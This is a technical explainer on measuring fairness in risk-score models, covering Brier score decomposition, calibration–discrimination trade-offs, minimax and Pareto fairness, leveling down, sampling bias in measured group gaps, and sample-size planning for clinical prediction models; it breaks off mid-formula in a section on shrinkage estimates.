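Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) argue in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a risk model is fair if it is about equally informative for every group. They divide this into similar calibration and similar discrimination, and want a separate measure for each that does not depend on prevalence or group size. They object to the Brier score because it combines the two properties. For discrimination they use the AUROC, and for calibration an error measure with a correction for small samples. They need both because a model that predicts the group's prevalence for everybody in it is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. In their case studies of juvenile reoffending and depression, the models did well on both properties for some groups, on only one for others and on neither for the rest.

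Average precision and the F1 score, two popular measures for rare outcomes, would not be suitable replacements. Both depend on prevalence, so they do not allow meaningful comparisons between groups that differ in it, according to the article on *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance between subgroups. The AUROC does not have this problem.

The two measures have no common unit, so if group A has the better AUROC and group B the better calibration, they don't show which group is better off. Flores and colleagues make this point in defense of proper scoring rules, and Zhu and colleagues recommend the Brier score for such cases. The three-part split of the Brier score is a compromise, since reliability and resolution are in the same units and are both terms in the total score. It only partly meets the request of Petersen and colleagues, because the maximum resolution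 still depends on prevalence.

The documentation for *eval_bs_parity*, the fairmetrics package's function for Brier score parity, calls the score a measure of calibration, but calibration is only one part of the score, the reliability term. Suppose a model forecasts 50% for everybody. Every forecast is off by one half, so the Brier score is 0.25 in any group and the function would report no difference. But if half of one group and a tenth of the other have the outcome, the forecasts are exactly right on average in the first group and 40 percentage points too high in the second.

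Calibration also competes with another common demand, that people with the same outcome should get similar forecasts whatever their group. Petersen and colleagues reject this demand, known as separation, because it conflicts with calibration whenever prevalences differ. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate the size of the conflict. Their result applies to models that are calibrated over the whole population, though perhaps not within each group:

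miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = Brier score × (group 1's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

Miscalibration here is the difference in outcome rates between members of the two groups who got the same forecast. Imbalance is the difference in average forecasts between members who had the same outcome. Both are averages that give the most weight to where the groups overlap.

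The earlier example has two equally large groups, with prevalences of 5% and 30%. If the second is group 1, it makes up 86% of the people with the outcome and 42% of those without it. If the model gives everyone a forecast of 17.5%, the Brier score is 0.144 and the right-hand side is 0.0625. The right-hand side is then all miscalibration, because the same forecast corresponds to a 5% risk in one group and a 30% risk in the other. If the model instead gives each group its own prevalence, the Brier score drops to 0.129 and the right-hand side to 0.056. The right-hand side is then all imbalance, because two people who stay healthy get forecasts 25 percentage points apart if they belong to different groups.

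A better model reduces the total, and an adjustment that leaves the overall Brier score unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to the other. The terms can be positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a total of zero does not prove that a model treats both groups well. But if prevalence differs between the groups, both kinds of unfairness can disappear only if the Brier score is zero, which means the model must predict every outcome with certainty and never be wrong.

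## Mathematical results on whether group risks can be made equal

Even the best possible model can perform worse for one group than for another, because one group's outcomes may be harder to predict. Changing the model can close the part of a gap caused by this difference only by making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

### The lowest achievable risk

For one person with a true probability of q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as shown earlier. Now let q_a(x) be the true probability for a member of group a with features x, and average over the group:

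R_a(h) = E[ q_a(X)(1 − q_a(X)) | group = a ] + E[ (h(X) − q_a(X))² | group = a ]

The average of q_a(1 − q_a) is the group's lowest achievable risk, whatever the classifier h. The rest of the group's risk is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the group's true probabilities. Martinez and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes, using the summed form of the Brier score.

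Suppose half the people in each of two groups have the outcome. In group A, half the members have a true probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9. In group B, the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. A perfect model gives everyone their true probability, and its results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 50% |
| Brier score of a perfect model | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of a perfect model at a 50% threshold | 90% | 70% |

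The Brier gap is 0.12 and the accuracy gap is 20 percentage points, even though prevalence is equal and the model has no faults. Closing the Brier gap would require moving group A's forecasts about 0.35 away from their correct values, from 0.1 to 0.45 and from 0.9 to 0.55. The accuracy gap would still be 20 points, because none of those forecasts would cross the threshold. Closing the accuracy gap would require reversing a random quarter of the decisions in group A.

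### Noise, bias and variance

Most models are not perfect, so part of a gap usually comes from the distance between forecasts and true probabilities. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag divide that distance into two parts by imagining that the same method is trained on many different samples. Let m be the average forecast that a person would get across those samples. Then

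expected (h − q)² = (m − q)² + variance of h around m

They call (m − q)² the bias and the lowest achievable risk the noise. If someone's true probability is 0.3, and the fitted models forecast 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise is 0.21, the bias 0.01 and the variance 0.01. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

expected gap = abs( difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance )

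Each part has a different remedy:

| Part that differs between groups | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few training cases from one group, or more varied features in it | More data, especially from that group |
| Bias | A model too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Noise | Recorded features that predict the outcome less well in one group | New features |

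Accuracy can be split in a similar way, except that variance reduces the expected error where the method usually predicts the wrong category. In those cases, an unusual training sample may lead it to predict the right one.

If the noise differs between groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless someone adds information or makes the predictions worse than the best achievable ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that analysts should look for the cause of a gap before they constrain a model to remove it. They estimate the effect of more data by fitting a curve to each group's risk at different training sizes n:

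risk = α n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, while δ is the noise plus any bias that more data will not remove.

A test on US census records used a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its Brier score was 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Fitted curves implied that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positives. In a separate study of book ratings, the curves implied that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap in squared error.

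Noise is much harder to estimate. For the income data, one method put the lowest achievable error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another put the rate for men between 0.1% and 4%, which does not overlap the first range. Both methods show that men's incomes are harder to predict. This is unsurprising because fewer women in the data had high incomes, and rare outcomes allow lower error rates. But neither method gives a reliable estimate of how much of the gap is noise.

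New features can lower the noise, so a group's lowest achievable risk can change. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the income model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case finer job categories could help. Fallah and colleagues mention a similar problem in lending, where research has found that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

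### One model for two groups

A perfect model in the first example could give members of each group their true probabilities. Many real models cannot, because they lack access to group membership or the law prohibits using it. If people with the same features have different probabilities depending on their group, a shared forecast must be wrong for at least one group.

In the simplest case, there are no useful features, so everyone must get the same forecast h. Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B have the outcome. The Brier scores are then 0.16 + (h − 0.2)² in group A and 0.24 + (h − 0.4)² in group B.

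| Shared forecast | Group A | Group B | Brier gap | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A classifier is on the Pareto front if no other available classifier is at least as good for every group and better for one of them. All forecasts between 20% and 40% are on the front, since any change that helps one group harms the other. A forecast of 50% is not on it, because 40% is better for both groups.

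Martinez and colleagues show how to find points on the front by minimizing a weighted sum of the group risks. For the Brier score, the best shared forecast is then a weighted average of the groups' true probabilities. A group influences the forecast for a given set of features more if its weight is larger or those features are more common in it. Ordinary training weights groups by their size, so if group A made up 80% of the population, the forecast here would be 24%, and the Brier scores would be 0.162 for A and 0.266 for B.

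The minimax criterion chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-group risk, which here is the forecast of 40%. Equalizing the groups' risks requires a forecast of 50%, which contains no information about either group and gives both a worse score. In general, the minimax classifier is at least as good for every group as any classifier that equalizes their risks. When all groups have the same risk, that risk is also the worst-group risk, so it cannot be lower than the minimax classifier's worst-group risk, and every group's risk under the minimax classifier is at or below that level. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) states the same result for error rates.

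Equalizing risk does not always cause unnecessary harm. If the true probabilities were 20% and 80%, a shared forecast of 50% would again give both groups 0.25, but now no other shared forecast would be better for both, and 50% would also be the minimax forecast. Fallah and colleagues give a condition for this in linear regression: the difference in noise between the groups must be no larger than the increase in a group's loss from using the other group's best model. With probabilities of 20% and 40%, the same comparison fails, because the noise differs by 0.08 and the loss increases by only 0.2², or 0.04.

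A single model can minimize both groups' risks if the same features imply the same outcome probability in both groups, or if a person's group can be determined from the features. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, where each group has its lowest achievable risk. A gap remains if those risks differ.

Some criteria are not meant to remove that remaining gap. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares several ways to choose a point on the front, including minimax regret, which minimizes the largest excess of any group's risk over its own lowest achievable risk. In the table, minimax regret selects the forecast of 30%, where both groups are 0.01 above their minimum and the gap is 0.08. This is reasonable for someone who wants to judge the model apart from the difficulty of the task. But minimax regret takes the recorded features as given, so it provides no reason to improve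 a group's poor records.

### Two groups and more than two

With two groups, the point on the Pareto front with the smallest gap also has the lowest worst-group risk. Moving along the front lowers one group's risk and raises the other's. While group B has the higher risk, each step that lowers it also lowers the worst-group risk and narrows the gap. This continues until the risks are equal or the front ends.

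With three groups, a classifier can raise both the highest and the lowest risk and still be on the front because it lowers the risk for the group in between. The gap may then shrink even though the worst-served group becomes worse off, as in the earlier example with three groups of patients.

The minimax criterion can also leave many classifiers tied when there are more than two groups. A classifier with group risks of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 ties with one whose risks are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, because their highest risks are equal. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimizing the second-highest risk among all minimax classifiers, then the third-highest, and so on. That rule would choose the second classifier.

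### The dispute over leveling down

Philosophers and lawyers use the term leveling down for making a better-off group worse off to achieve equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues against it because the worse-served group gains nothing directly. In cancer screening, for example, equalizing miss rates could mean missing more tumours in one group and no fewer in the other. An alternative is to require a minimum level of performance for every group, such as a minimum sensitivity, and to improve the model for any group that falls short.

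The best argument for equality is as a test for injustice. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), comparing groups can help check for structural injustice without being a theory of how to distribute benefits. A minimum standard could miss such injustice if every group met it but one did much better than the rest. Large systematic gaps in error rates may also violate anti-discrimination law. Martinez and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether to require equality. If the rules require a gap of zero, they recommend starting from the minimax classifier and raising the risk of the better-served groups only as far as needed.

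Leveling down also happens in practice. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested methods meant to make image classifiers fairer. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the methods narrowed the gap in sensitivity but lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-served one. Part of the explanation is that a large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so training errors are close to zero in all groups and there are no differences to balance. Nearly all of the gap on new images comes from variance rather than noise or bias. The only method they tested that improved results for the worst-served groups generated extra training images for them.

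These results support reporting the gap and looking for its causes, but using worst-group risk to choose between models. Training a model only to minimize the gap may make it worse for every group.

### The accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin's identity, stated earlier, limits how far a model can avoid two kinds of unfairness besides unequal group risk: miscalibration and imbalance between groups. Let Z be a score calibrated over the whole population, let Y be the outcome, and let G be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other.

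The proof uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. The covariance of outcome and group is the average covariance among people with the same forecast, plus the part that the forecasts account for. Calibration makes the second part equal to Cov(Z, G):

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(Z, G)

The covariance of forecast and group splits in the same way, this time among people with the same outcome:

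Cov(Z, G) = imbalance + Cov(average Z for each outcome, average G for each outcome)

Let D be group 1's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. For a yes-or-no outcome, Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) × D. Calibration also makes the last covariance equal to Var(Z) × D. Substituting gives

miscalibration + imbalance = (Var(Y) − Var(Z)) × D = overall Brier score × D

The last step works because the Brier score of a calibrated forecast is uncertainty minus resolution, which here are Var(Y) and Var(Z).

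If the Brier score is 0.15 and group 1 makes up 40% of the people with the outcome and 20% of those without it, the total is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. This looks small because each difference between the groups in the two sums is multiplied by the share of people it concerns and by s(1 − s), where s is group 1's share of those people. Suppose the overall prevalence is 30% and the score is calibrated within each group, so the whole total is imbalance. The weights then add up to 0.184, and members of group 1 would get forecasts about 16 percentage points higher (0.03 / 0.184), on average, than members of the other group with the same outcome. Reducing the Brier score to 0.10 would reduce that difference to about 11 points.

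The total differs from the Brier gap, and either can be zero when the other is not. In the first example of this section, both groups had a prevalence of 50%, so D and the total are both zero, but the Brier gap was 0.12. If two equally large groups have prevalences of 30% and 70% and everyone's forecast is their group's prevalence, both Brier scores are 0.21 and the gap is zero. But D is 0.4 and the total is 0.084, which consists entirely of imbalance.

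Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four public datasets, covering reoffending, income, credit risk and bank marketing. They trained four types of model with more and more features and recalibrated each one. The total closely followed the predicted line as the Brier score fell, although the split between miscalibration and imbalance shifted and some terms changed sign. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that recalibrated models in ordinary samples meet its assumptions well enough.

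Their other experiment is more informative about fairness methods. They tested methods from two widely used software libraries. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the methods also tended to make predictions less accurate, which raised the total. They also tested penalizing a model for imbalance among people with the outcome. On the reoffending data, this increased the imbalance among people who did not reoffend so much that it changed direction. On some other datasets, both imbalances improved.

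The link to accuracy is weaker for outcomes with more than two values. For instance, a more accurate model of income in dollars could have a larger total.

### Models trained on finite samples

The Pareto front describes what someone could achieve with full knowledge of the population. Fallah and colleagues study what happens when a planner chooses a point on it but has to estimate the model from data. They analyze linear regression for two groups, r and b. The planner minimizes the weighted risk λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b, where λ is the weight on group r.

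They prove that estimation error affects the group risks much more than the weighted total. The shared forecast from the earlier table illustrates this. With equal weights, the best forecast is 30%, the group risks are 0.17 and 0.25, and their average is 0.21. If a random sample leads to a forecast of 32% instead, the risks become 0.1744 and 0.2464. Their average rises by only 0.0004, but the gap falls from 0.080 to 0.072. A forecast of 28% would raise the average by the same amount but widen the gap to 0.088.

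At the planner's chosen point, small changes in the model help one group about as much as they harm the other, after weighting. Estimation error therefore increases the weighted total risk only in proportion to the square of the error, while each group's risk changes in proportion to the error itself. In large samples, the increase in weighted risk shrinks like 1/n, but the typical shift in a group's risk shrinks only like 1/√n. Four times as much data cuts the increase to a quarter but only halves the shift. A model can therefore be very close to the best weighted risk and still have a noticeably different gap between groups from the one the planner intended.

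The direction of the shift depends partly on chance. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probability that estimation lowers a particular group's risk approaches a limit of at least one half as the sample grows. Estimation cannot lower both groups' risks in the same sample, because their weighted total would then fall below its minimum.

Groups with equal numbers of training cases can still have unequal losses. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues drew 30 people from each of two groups, with 15 features that varied 2.5 times as much in group b. Estimating the model from these samples raised group b's risk more, on average, than the other group's. When the features varied equally but the groups had 50 and 30 people, the increases were about the same. Both groups use the same fitted model, so extra data from either can help both, but errors in the model's coefficients raise risk more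 in the group whose features vary more.

The best way to collect data depends on whether the planner knows the distribution of features in each group. If the planner knows it, perhaps from administrative records, they should sample more from the group with the larger weight, the noisier outcomes or the more variable features. Not knowing it adds an error that grows with the square of the difference between the groups' true coefficients. To reduce this error, the planner should sample the groups more equally, even when they care more about one group.

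The exact results are for linear regression, but the same pattern holds to a first approximation in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Another result bounds the error in the pair of group risks for all values of λ at once. With high probability, this error is at most of order 1/√n_r + 1/√n_b, where n_r and n_b are the numbers of training cases from each group. A planner can therefore compare many fitted models before choosing a weight, but the comparison is less reliable when either group has little data.

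## Simulation studies of gaps measured on small groups

The formulas so far treat each group's risk as known. In practice, an auditor estimates it from a sample, and in a small sample chance alone can change accuracy by several points. The change is rarely the same for two groups, so the auditor will usually measure a gap even when the classifier works equally well for both. Simulations help because the researcher sets the true gap and can check how far the measured gap is from it.

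### How chance produces a gap

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in two groups, and an auditor tests it on 50 people from one and 5,000 from the other. The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n people, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

standard error = √( A(1 − A) / n )

This gives standard errors of 5.7 percentage points for the small group and 0.6 for the large one. The standard error of the difference is also 5.7 points, almost all of it from the small group. When chance errors follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 standard errors. The auditor can therefore expect a measured gap of about 4.5 points even though the true gap is zero.

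The expected gap between the highest and lowest group accuracies grows with the number of groups. With ten groups of 50 people each, it is about 3.1 standard errors, or about 17 points.

Each group's measured accuracy is right on average, and so is the signed difference between two groups. The bias enters when the auditor drops the sign. A chance difference of +5 points and one of −5 points cancel out in an average, but both count as a gap of 5. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so for a measured difference D

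E|D| ≥ |E(D)|

The max-min gap is also convex, so the same argument applies.

The bias becomes small once the true gap is large compared with the noise. With the same two group sizes, the expected measured gap is about 6.2 points when the true gap is 5 points, and about 10.2 points when the true gap is 10. Chance therefore inflates the measured gap most when there is no true gap, which is also when a false alarm is most harmful.

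### Six summaries of many groups

Lum and colleagues tested six ways to summarize differences across many groups. Five of them, including the max-min gap and the variance, appeared earlier. The sixth is the generalized entropy index, a measure of economic inequality that some fairness software uses.

One simulation study divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. The groups' true performance was spaced evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and each person's result was drawn at random. The study repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. All six measures of the gap between groups were too high on average, even when every group had a true performance of 90%, meaning there was no true gap.

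The bias grew with the number of groups because each group then had fewer people. This distorts comparisons between characteristics. If a model's true performance varies equally by age and by language, but there are 15 age groups and 40 languages, the measured disparity will tend to be larger for language. Developers might then constrain the model to fix a problem it doesn't have and lower its accuracy for everyone. The link between bias and the number of groups depends on equal group sizes, though. A characteristic with a few groups of very unequal size can produce more bias than one with many groups of moderate size.

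For most of these measures there is no simple formula for the bias. The variance is the exception. If σ_k is the standard error for group k and K is the number of groups, then

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k²

Real differences between groups and sampling error are independent, so the variance of the observed values is the sum of the variances from each. If every group has a true accuracy of 80%, sampling error adds 0.00016 to the variance with 5 groups of 1,000 people each, and 0.0032 with 100 groups of 50. In the second case, the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, even though the true accuracies don't differ.

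Since the extra term is known, an analyst can estimate it and subtract it. With Y_k as the observed accuracy in group k and n_k as its size,

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ Y_k(1 − Y_k) / n_k

Lum and colleagues set negative values to zero. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and Hedges and Olkin later popularized it for measuring how much results vary between studies.

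In the invented readmission data, which has groups of 800, 150 and 50 patients, the observed variance of the error rate across groups is 0.0233. The correction for sampling error subtracts 0.0020, four fifths of which comes from group C. This leaves 0.0213, so sampling error explains little of the disparity in this example. The correction matters less when the differences between groups are larger or when fewer of the groups are small.

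### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

An estimate also needs an interval that shows its uncertainty. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate one. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed people, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

Measures of disparity computed on bootstrap samples are much too high, because the observed accuracies already contain one round of sampling error and each bootstrap sample adds another. Suppose 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance between groups is 0, the observed variance is about 0.0032, and the variance in a typical bootstrap sample is about 0.0063. The correction above subtracts only one round of error, which leaves about 0.003 instead of 0.

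Lum and colleagues therefore derived a double correction. Let Y*_k be the accuracy of group k in a bootstrap sample. From the variance in that sample they subtract

(1/K) Σ [ 2Y*_k(1 − Y*_k) / n_k − Y*_k(1 − Y*_k) / n_k² ]

The first term removes both rounds of sampling error. The second makes a small adjustment because the bootstrap draws from the observed accuracy instead of the true one, and Y_k(1 − Y_k) is slightly too low on average.

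The method was tested on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and true performance was either 80% in every group or spread from 10% to 90% across groups. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 runs, which should be about 95% of the time.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
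|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When there was no real disparity, the uncorrected intervals never included zero, so an auditor who relied on them would have reported a disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals in the first two rows include the true value slightly too often, partly because variance cannot be negative, so an interval can miss a true variance of zero only by being entirely above it.

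Lum and colleagues then applied both methods to the Adult income dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Their model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and was 87.3% accurate on the 30% of records they had held back for testing. They compared 8 age groups, 5 racial groups and the 40 combinations of age and race. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

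For sensitivity (the true positive rate), the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both age and race, but the double-corrected intervals included it. A conventional audit would therefore have reported a clear disparity, even though the data are consistent with equal sensitivity in every group. Sensitivity may still differ between groups, and a larger sample might well reveal a difference.

The double correction has a weakness with the smallest groups. A group of one person has an observed accuracy of either 0% or 100%, so Y(1 − Y) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though the estimate is highly uncertain. Many combinations of race and age in the Adult data contain only one person. Lum and colleagues tried only the simplest form of the bootstrap, and they recommend comparing their method with others from the literature on combining studies.

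### Bias in the reliability term and in calibration errors

A group's mean Brier score is unbiased because it is an average of individual penalties. As with accuracy, bias appears only in the absolute difference between groups. But the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is biased upward even within a single group.

To see why, take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of n_k people who all have a forecast of p_k. The share of them with the outcome will differ from p_k by chance, and the expected squared difference is p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k. Reliability weights each bin by its share of the group, n_k/n. The bin sizes cancel, and

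expected reliability of a calibrated model = (1/n) Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

With ten bins and forecasts of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the sum is about 1.7. The expected reliability is then 0.008 in a group of 200 people and 0.00008 in a group of 20,000, so the model appears a hundred times worse calibrated in the smaller group, although the true reliability is zero in both.

Since the total Brier score is unbiased, the other terms must offset this error. Most of the offset comes from the resolution term, which is about 0.007 too high in the group of 200 if the bins are equally full. A small group therefore tends to show worse calibration and better discrimination than it has.

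For the earlier split of the readmission data, the formula gives an expected reliability of about 0.0004 in group A and 0.006 in group C if the model is perfectly calibrated. The actual values were 0.0007 and 0.0487, so chance could easily explain the value in group A but not the one in group C.

The most common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, has the same fault. It sorts forecasts into bins and averages the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the outcome rate in each bin. With 15 bins and forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model would average roughly 0.09 in a group of 200 and 0.009 in a group of 20,000.

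Petersen and colleagues compared several such measures in a simulation. They drew forecasts evenly between 0 and 1 and set each person's true risk equal to either the forecast or its square. The first model is perfectly calibrated, while the second is poorly calibrated, with a true calibration error of about 0.17. They generated 100 datasets at each sample size and compared the estimates with the true values.

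The standard measures were far too high in small samples, especially for the well-calibrated model. Two existing repairs both helped. One is to choose the number of bins from the data: use as many as possible while the outcome rate still rises from each bin to the next. The other is to subtract the expected chance error from each bin, much as Lum and colleagues do for the variance across groups:

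corrected squared error = Σ (n_k/n) × [ (p_k − q_k)² − q_k(1 − q_k)/(n_k − 1) ]

Here q_k is the observed outcome rate in the bin. The square root of the total is the debiased root mean squared calibration error. Petersen and colleagues combined the two repairs, with at least 10 people in every bin, and found that the combination worked better than either repair alone. They recommend it for comparing groups of different sizes, and the *meval* toolbox, which Petersen helped to write, includes it.

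The measure reduces the bias but does not remove uncertainty. An unbiased estimate from 100 people can still be far from the truth, as Petersen and colleagues found in a case study on juvenile reoffending. They advise reporting a confidence interval for each group, with a calibration plot, instead of a single difference or ratio. This avoids the bias from dropping the sign of the gap, but readers must then judge whether the groups differ, which they cannot tell from overlapping intervals alone.

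### Standard errors of the two gaps

For independent groups, the uncertainty of a gap comes from adding the squared standard errors of its two parts:

standard error of an accuracy gap = √( A_a(1 − A_a)/n_a + A_b(1 − A_b)/n_b )

standard error of a Brier gap = √( s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b )

In the second formula, s² is the variance of the squared errors within a group. It has to be estimated from the data because groups with the same mean Brier score can have different variances. If everyone gets a forecast of 50%, every squared error is 0.25 and the variance is zero, whereas confident forecasts give many small squared errors and a few large ones.

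Here are the results for the readmission example, with approximate 95% intervals of 1.96 standard errors on each side.

| Gap | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (800 and 150 patients) | 10 points (3 to 17) | 0.077 (0.030 to 0.124) |
| A and C (800 and 50 patients) | 30 points (16 to 44) | 0.197 (0.11 to 0.29) |

Neither interval for A and C includes zero, but both are wide. Testing more patients from group A would hardly narrow them. With 80,000 patients from A instead of 800, the standard error of the accuracy gap between A and C would only fall from 7.0 to 6.9 points.

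The same formulas show how many people an audit needs. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that the study would find a statistically significant difference in 80% of repeated samples if the true gap had the assumed size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ A_a(1 − A_a) + A_b(1 − A_b) ] / (A_a − A_b)²

Detecting a difference between 85% and 80% accuracy takes about 900 people per group. A difference between 85% and 75% takes about 250, because doubling the gap cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. If one group is so large that its accuracy is known almost exactly, the other still needs about 500 people to detect the 5-point difference. With groups of 50 and 5,000, the true gap must be around 16 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

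For a Brier gap, the variances s² replace the terms in square brackets. With the variances from groups A and B, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 2,400 people in each.

### Why the number of events matters

Only people who have the outcome contribute to sensitivity, so a large group with few events gives an uncertain estimate. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give formulas for planning a study around the desired precision:

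people needed for accuracy = A(1 − A) / (standard error)²

people needed for sensitivity = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / ( (standard error)² × prevalence )

The suggested 95% interval is no more than 10 points wide, which means a standard error of about 2.6 points. If accuracy is 80%, about 250 people are enough. If sensitivity is 80%, about 250 people with the outcome are needed, which at a prevalence of 5% means a sample of nearly 5,000. A sample large enough to compare accuracy between groups can therefore be far too small to compare the share of cases the model misses.

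Whittle and colleagues also warn that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable in small samples and for proportions close to 0% or 100%. If a model flags all 10 deaths in a group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its sensitivity were certainly 100%. A simple alternative, the Agresti–Coull interval, first adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data. The interval would then run from roughly 65% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty of an estimate based on 10 deaths.

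In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show how strongly such limits affect what an audit finds. They generated artificial patients for 16 prediction tasks and compared groups on 15 characteristics, such as race, income and housing. They measured disparity as the larger of the differences in sensitivity and in false positive rate. A characteristic's disparity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of tasks in which that disparity was statistically significant. When they divided each disparity by the smallest one the data could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78.

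Statistical significance therefore depends heavily on the size of the groups and the number of events in them. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit that finds no significant gap looks the same whether the model works equally well for everyone or the sample was too small to detect a gap. Their data are synthetic, so the correlations apply to their simulation and not to any hospital.

### Sample-size guidance for clinical models

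Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, criticize the common rule that a study validating a prediction model should include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. The right number also depends on how the forecasts are distributed and how precise the estimates must be.

Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of them. They simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a forecast of 90%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. They calculated that a study would need 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, to estimate calibration precisely enough. Whittle and colleagues later found that this many patients would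 also be enough to estimate accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the same example.

These totals are for a whole study population. Achieving the same precision within a group that makes up 2% of patients would require a study of about 47,000 people. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, from the same series, tells researchers to check performance by sex, ethnicity and other key characteristics, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". Samples from many minorities will be too small unless researchers deliberately recruit more people from those groups.

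A small group can also cause problems earlier, when researchers fit the model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, provide a way to predict how uncertain individual forecasts will be. Fisher's information measures how much a dataset reveals about a model's coefficients. They divide it into the number of people n and the average information per person, I. If x contains a new patient's features, then

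variance of the patient's forecast, in log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

The analyst has to assume a plausible model and a distribution of features, perhaps from earlier research. The formula then gives an expected interval for each type of patient before anyone collects new data. Patients with unusual features get wider intervals because the dataset contains little information about people like them.

Riley and colleagues applied this to acute kidney injury in intensive care, where 72% of patients were White and 2% were Asian. If the model used ethnicity as a predictor, standard criteria required at least 795 patients. At that size, the average 95% interval around a patient's risk would be 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. The overall average of 17 points obscures the much wider intervals for the last three groups.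 With a decision threshold of 10%, the average probability of placing a patient's risk on the wrong side of the threshold was 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients.

Leaving ethnicity out of the model made the intervals equally wide, at 17 points for both White and Asian patients with a sample of 511. This may only exchange variance for bias, even though it looks fairer, because a model without ethnicity will be wrong for some patients if the same test results imply different risks in different groups. The intervals don't include this error because they are calculated as if the chosen model were correct.

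The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, from December 2025, extends the method to outcomes that occur over time. In a breast cancer example with 920 women, the expected error in a woman's estimated risk was 3.2 percentage points for premenopausal women and 2.7 for postmenopausal women, because only 26% of the women were premenopausal. The third part, from April 2026, covers continuous outcomes and warns that samples meeting existing recommendations can still leave individual predictions very uncertain.

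### Estimates that share information between groups

Collecting thousands more people is often impossible. Another option is to use data from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, begin with two simple estimates of a group's risk. One is the group's own average, which is unbiased but noisy. The other is the average over everybody, which is stable but ignores any real differences. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either:

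estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

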